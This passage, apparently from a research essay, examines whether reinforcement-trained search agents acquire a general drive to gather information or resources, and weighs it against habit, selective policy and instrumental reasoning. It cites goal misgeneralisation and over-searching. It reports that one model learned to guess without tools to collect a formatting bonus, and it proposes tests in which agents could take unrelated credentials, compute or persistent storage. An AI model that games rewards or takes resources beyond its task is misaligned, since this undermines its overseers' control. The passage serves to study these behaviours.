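In the four-or-more version, tool use fell further than the idealised model allows. That model treats each question separately, and its equations imply that tool use moves towards the share of initially right runs that used a tool. With the values above, that share is about 28%, far above the 5.4% in the test. The 28% is a rough estimate because it assumes that when the model uses tools is unrelated to how hard the question is. A likely reason for the gap is that a real model uses the same weights for every question, so learning on one question also changes its behaviour on others.

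### What the reward leaves open

Knowing why training rewarded a behaviour doesn't settle what the model learned. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of their mazes, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was worthwhile. When the researchers made keys more common than chests, the agents kept collecting more keys than they could use.

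By close analogy, a search agent trained only on questions where information is scarce might come to treat information as worth having in itself. The argument from the reward can't rule this out, because the agent would behave almost identically during training whether it sought information for its own sake or for the answer. The difference would show only in situations unlike those in training.

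However, the key experiment is more direct evidence of a carried-over habit than of a general drive. The agents collected more of what they had learned to collect, in mazes much like their training mazes. The experiment provides no evidence that they would also have gathered other objects in an unrelated game.

Over-searching is the most direct evidence that search agents keep searching after it stops helping. It supports a general drive to acquire only to the extent that habit wouldn't also produce it. Suppose the initial probability that an agent has such a drive is 10%, and that agents with the drive over-search in 50% of cases. If agents without it over-search in only 10% of cases, observing one case of over-searching raises the probability of a drive to 36%. If habit makes agents without the drive over-search in 40% of cases, the same observation raises the probability only to 12%.

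It is less clear whether a policy trained on many kinds of long task would generalise beyond search. Developers increasingly train one model on search, coding and other work with tools, and gathering information before acting tends to help in all of them. A model might learn one broad tendency to acquire what could be useful instead of a separate rule for each task. Tool use fell steeply in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that tendencies do spread from one question to another.

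Rufus-Air shows why such spreading is hard to trace. After training on general tool use and coding, but before its search stage, the model already opened 22.1 pages per BrowseComp question, compared with 7.3 for the public version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has the same base model. The runs it imitated at the start of training included web research by other agents, which is a simpler explanation than the possibility that coding practice taught it to read its sources more thoroughly. Nobody appears to have tested whether a tendency learned from searching spreads to acquiring access or resources.

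### Tests that would separate the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions once searching stops helping.

| Situation | Selective policy | Carried-over habit | Instrumental reasoning | General drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching costs reward | Searches less | Searches less, perhaps after a delay | Searches less once it knows the cost | Searches more than the reward justifies |
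| Searching can't help | Few searches | Many searches | Few, if it recognises the situation | Many searches |
| The answer is confirmed | Stops | May continue | Stops | Continues |
| Useful but unrelated things are within reach | Ignores them | Ignores them | Takes them only if they serve a goal | Takes them |

A habit and a drive predict nearly the same behavior, except toward unrelated things. It is also hard to distinguish a selective policy from instrumental reasoning using search counts alone. Changing the stated goal could separate these two, for example by telling the agent that a quick guess is enough. An agent that reasons about what information is for should then stop early, even if it had never seen such an instruction in training, while a policy fixed by past rewards might keep searching.

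The agent's written reasoning also provides some evidence, though an agent can write a sensible reason for a search it would have made anyway. A better test is to change the facts the reasoning depends on and see whether the agent still searches.

### What Rufus-Air learned in its search training

Search training changed how often Rufus-Air used tools, in different directions on different benchmarks. Chang and colleagues counted the model's tool use before and after this training on BrowseComp, Seal-0 (fact-finding questions for which search results tend to conflict) and HLE-Verified (a checked set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam).

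| Benchmark | Searches per run | Pages opened per run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 47.6 → 51.9 | 22.1 → 22.2 | 34.2% → 37.2% |
| Seal-0 | 15.3 → 13.8 | 15.5 → 14.9 | 48.6% → 54.0% |
| HLE-Verified | 18.1 → 14.4 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 47.7% → 51.1% |

If training had strengthened either a general drive to gather information or a habit of searching, the model should have searched more on all three benchmarks. It searched 9% more on BrowseComp but 20% less on HLE-Verified, and became more accurate on both. The best explanation is that the model learned to search selectively, since BrowseComp's questions need long chains of searches much more often than those in the other two benchmarks.

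The changes during training support the same conclusion. The number of tool calls per run fell at first and then climbed back. During the fall, the median correct run became about four calls shorter and the median wrong run about seven, while accuracy on separate validation questions kept rising. During the climb, the median correct run still made about 25 calls, but the number of runs with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133 in the batches that Chang and colleagues compared. The share of these long runs that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%, which raised the number of successful long runs from about 12 to 57. The model therefore added length mainly where longer runs were starting to earn reward.

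The BrowseComp figures fit less well. Correct runs averaged about the same number of rounds of tool calls before and after the search stage (42.8 and 42.5), while the average for incorrect runs rose from 85.1 to 92.0. The increase in the overall average therefore came from incorrect runs. A selective policy can produce this pattern because it keeps searching while the answer is missing, but so can a habit of persisting when the search is hopeless.

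The reward may also have discouraged some searching directly. A run that used up its budget without an answer scored −0.1, and malformed tool calls reduced the reward for a correct answer. These penalties could explain part of the early fall in calls, but they are less likely to explain the fall on Seal-0 and HLE-Verified, where runs averaged around 30 rounds and should rarely have come near the limit.

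An earlier version of the reward gives a clearer sign of what the model would do when it didn't need to search. That version included a bonus for formatting the final answer correctly. The model learned to collect it by guessing without using any tools, and the team removed the bonus. A model with a strong drive to gather information should have kept searching even when guesses earned reward.

### Training that settled on few calls

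If training on right answers produced a general drive to use tools, the number of tool calls should keep growing as long as the budget allows. In three studies of maths and other reasoning tasks, the number of calls stayed low.

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could use a calculator, and the reward depended on the final answer. With one training method, calculator calls rose from fewer than one per run to about one, although the model could take up to ten turns. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 56.6% after 100 training steps and to 60.7% after 200.

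One call is usually enough to check a finished solution to a puzzle like this, so a selective policy would plateau at one. But imitation could also explain the plateau, because before reinforcement learning the model had learned from examples that typically contained a single calculator call, either to correct an error or to confirm the answer.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) removes that alternative, because the models it trained to solve maths problems with Python had seen no examples of tool use. The share of answers that used code dipped at first and then rose. The average number of calls often settled between one and two, even when the limit was much higher. Over 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once.

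Its final test results complicate this. Raising the limit from four calls to 20 increased the 1.5-billion-parameter model's "code ratio" from 2.2 to 4.1, but its average accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.2%. If this ratio counts calls per answer, the model made nearly twice as many calls for a gain of less than one percentage point. The extra calls could be another habit that persisted because calls weren't penalized.

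Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, paid models for using tools. Their reward for a right answer was

$$r = 1 + 0.1n$$

where $n$ is the number of tool calls, with a cap on the bonus. A right answer with three calls could therefore earn 1.3, compared with 1.0 for one with none. Even so, their strongest models reasoned longer and made fewer calls than the weaker ones, and over 70% of those calls succeeded. A model that had already learned to reason at length, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, stopped using tools almost entirely as training went on.

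The bonus makes this result more striking, because it gave any model with a general inclination to use tools an extra incentive to do so. But the recipe that produced the strongest models also penalised very long runs. The model that reasons at length was trained with the same recipe, so it may have made fewer tool calls to leave room for its reasoning. It also rarely used tools at the start. When none of the runs on a question contain a call, training provides no evidence that calls earn more.

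All three studies used tasks that a model can often solve without the tool, so a low number of calls on them doesn't predict a low number on BrowseComp. The results do count against the idea that access to a tool and a reward for right answers are enough to make a model use the tool as much as it can.

### Putting a price on tool calls

A more direct test is to penalize each call during training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a method for this called OTC (optimal tool calls), which bases the reward on both the correctness of the answer and how few calls the model needed. A selective policy should drop calls whose benefit is smaller than the penalty, with little or no loss of accuracy if many calls were useless.

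Calls did fall, but later papers report different effects on accuracy. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correct answers. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently reduced accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. However, *AdaTIR* proposes a rival method, and its comparison isn't quite equal because the OTC models were allowed three calls and its own models were allowed one.

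The method in *AdaTIR* discourages tool calls to a degree that depends on the question's difficulty. On AIME 24, a mathematics competition, it made 44.4% fewer calls than the baseline and was 6.6 points more accurate. The competition has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain amounts to two problems and is much less well established than the fall in calls.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) tested OTC's efficiency term within a larger reward, on a model that checks claims about scientific figures. Training with the term reduced tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, even though the test instructions encouraged both versions of the model to use tools. It also halved response length, and accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one benchmark and 5.1 on another.

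Tool use can also fall sharply early in training. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that answers questions using image tools went from about 0.63 calls per question to 0.10–0.12 within about 300 training steps. The paper attributes this to the model learning to call tools only where they help. In an experiment that penalizes tool calls, however, a similar fall could mean that the model stopped using tools before it had learned to use them well. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty at the start of training can have this effect.

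The experiments that penalized searches during training show that tool use responds to reward. They don't show whether the models had a drive to acquire beforehand, because the penalty could have weakened either a drive or a habit. A better test would add the penalty without further training. For instance, an experimenter could tell an agent trained without a search penalty that each search now lowers its score, then measure whether it stops once the penalty for another search exceeds the benefit. The experiments with displayed budgets are similar, but they gave agents a limit to stay under instead of a penalty to weigh.

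The measured tasks are also far from deep research. *ToolSciVer* and *OpenThinkIMG* involved about one call per question or fewer, and *AdaTIR*'s one-call limit kept its models in the same range. The missing experiment would train the same long-search agent with several different penalties for searching and report its number of searches and its accuracy on hard web questions.

### When searching can't help

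Unanswerable questions come closest to a test in which search is useless. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested often searched anyway and then gave a definite answer. For most models, runs that wrongly answered an unanswerable question used the most resources. A policy of searching selectively could account for some of this, because an agent may need a search or two to find out that a question has no answer, but repeated searches on the same question are harder to justify.

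Earlier questions in a conversation also affected whether a model declined to answer. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of up to nine turns, keeping the last question fixed and changing the earlier ones. When all the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable final question. When none of them were, it declined about as often as before or slightly more. This looks like a habit carried from one question to the next, since a stable drive to acquire information should depend much less on whether the earlier questions were answerable.

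The cost per correct response rose with the length of the conversation in all of these cases, but this is weaker evidence of growing search because the measure also counts the text that the model reads, and longer conversations contain more text.

When Xie and colleagues added a few examples to the instructions in which declining was the right response, the share of unanswerable questions that six models declined rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, the cost per correct response dropped from about 828 to 270. With the examples, its total cost per question was about 180. Since each search counts as 500, the model must have averaged fewer than one search for every two questions.

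A few examples can stop most of one model's searching without retraining. A habit, or a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, explains this better than a strong drive to acquire. The model could still have some drive and be holding back because it follows instructions well.

### After the answer is confirmed

An agent with a selective policy should stop once it has a well-supported answer. The maths studies offer some evidence of this behaviour. Most correct answers in *Agent RL Scaling Law* used code only once. In an example from Xu and Wang, the model checks its solution with the calculator and then answers. In the earlier experiments on tool credit, a model called Python again far more often after a failed call than after a successful one.

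Web search is harder to judge because an agent rarely gets definite confirmation of its answer. It may find the right game early and then spend 20 searches checking the remaining clues, which are wasted only if the evidence was already conclusive. *MiroThinker* reported redundant calls by its trained agent but didn't establish how many came after the agent had enough evidence.

An experiment could settle this by varying when the agent finds proof. Using a fixed collection of documents, the search tool could return, on the fifth search, the 20th or never, a page that confirms every clue, and researchers could count the searches that follow. If the agent kept searching for about as long in every case, it would have a habit or a drive. If it stopped soon after the page appeared, a selective policy or instrumental reasoning would be more likely. The searches would need to be free, since a cost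 could make even an acquisitive agent stop.

### Acquiring things unrelated to the task

The most important test of a general drive to acquire is whether agents take things that are useful in general but irrelevant to the question they were given. This test has the least evidence, because the agents in all of these studies could acquire search results, page text, enlarged images or the output of a calculation, but had few opportunities to take anything of that kind. Even a perfect record of how many searches they made would not test for a general drive to acquire.

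A suitable experiment would give an agent an ordinary research question and access to things it doesn't need to answer it, such as login details for an unrelated service, extra computing time or a file store that persists after the run. The instructions shouldn't mention these things. Including equally visible items with no general use would help to separate acquisition from clumsy exploration. An agent that opens every file it sees would take both kinds equally often, while an acquisitive one should prefer the useful ones.

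The agent would also need to know that the items couldn't improve its answer. Otherwise, it might take them as a sensible precaution on a hard question, which instrumental reasoning would explain. Offering the items after the agent has submitted its answer would remove most of this doubt, as long as the agent has no reason to expect another question.

The number of runs needed to test for a drive depends on how often an agent with one would act on it. If an agent with a drive took unrelated items in 20% of runs and one without took them in 1%, then 30 runs in which the agent took none would be strong evidence against a drive. The chance of that result would be $0.8^{30} \approx 0.1\%$ with a drive and $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ without one. If an agent with a drive took unrelated items in only 2% of runs, the chances would be 55% and 74%, and the same 30 runs would lower a 10% probability of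 a drive only to about 8%. Ruling out a weak or occasional drive would take hundreds or thousands of runs across many kinds of task.
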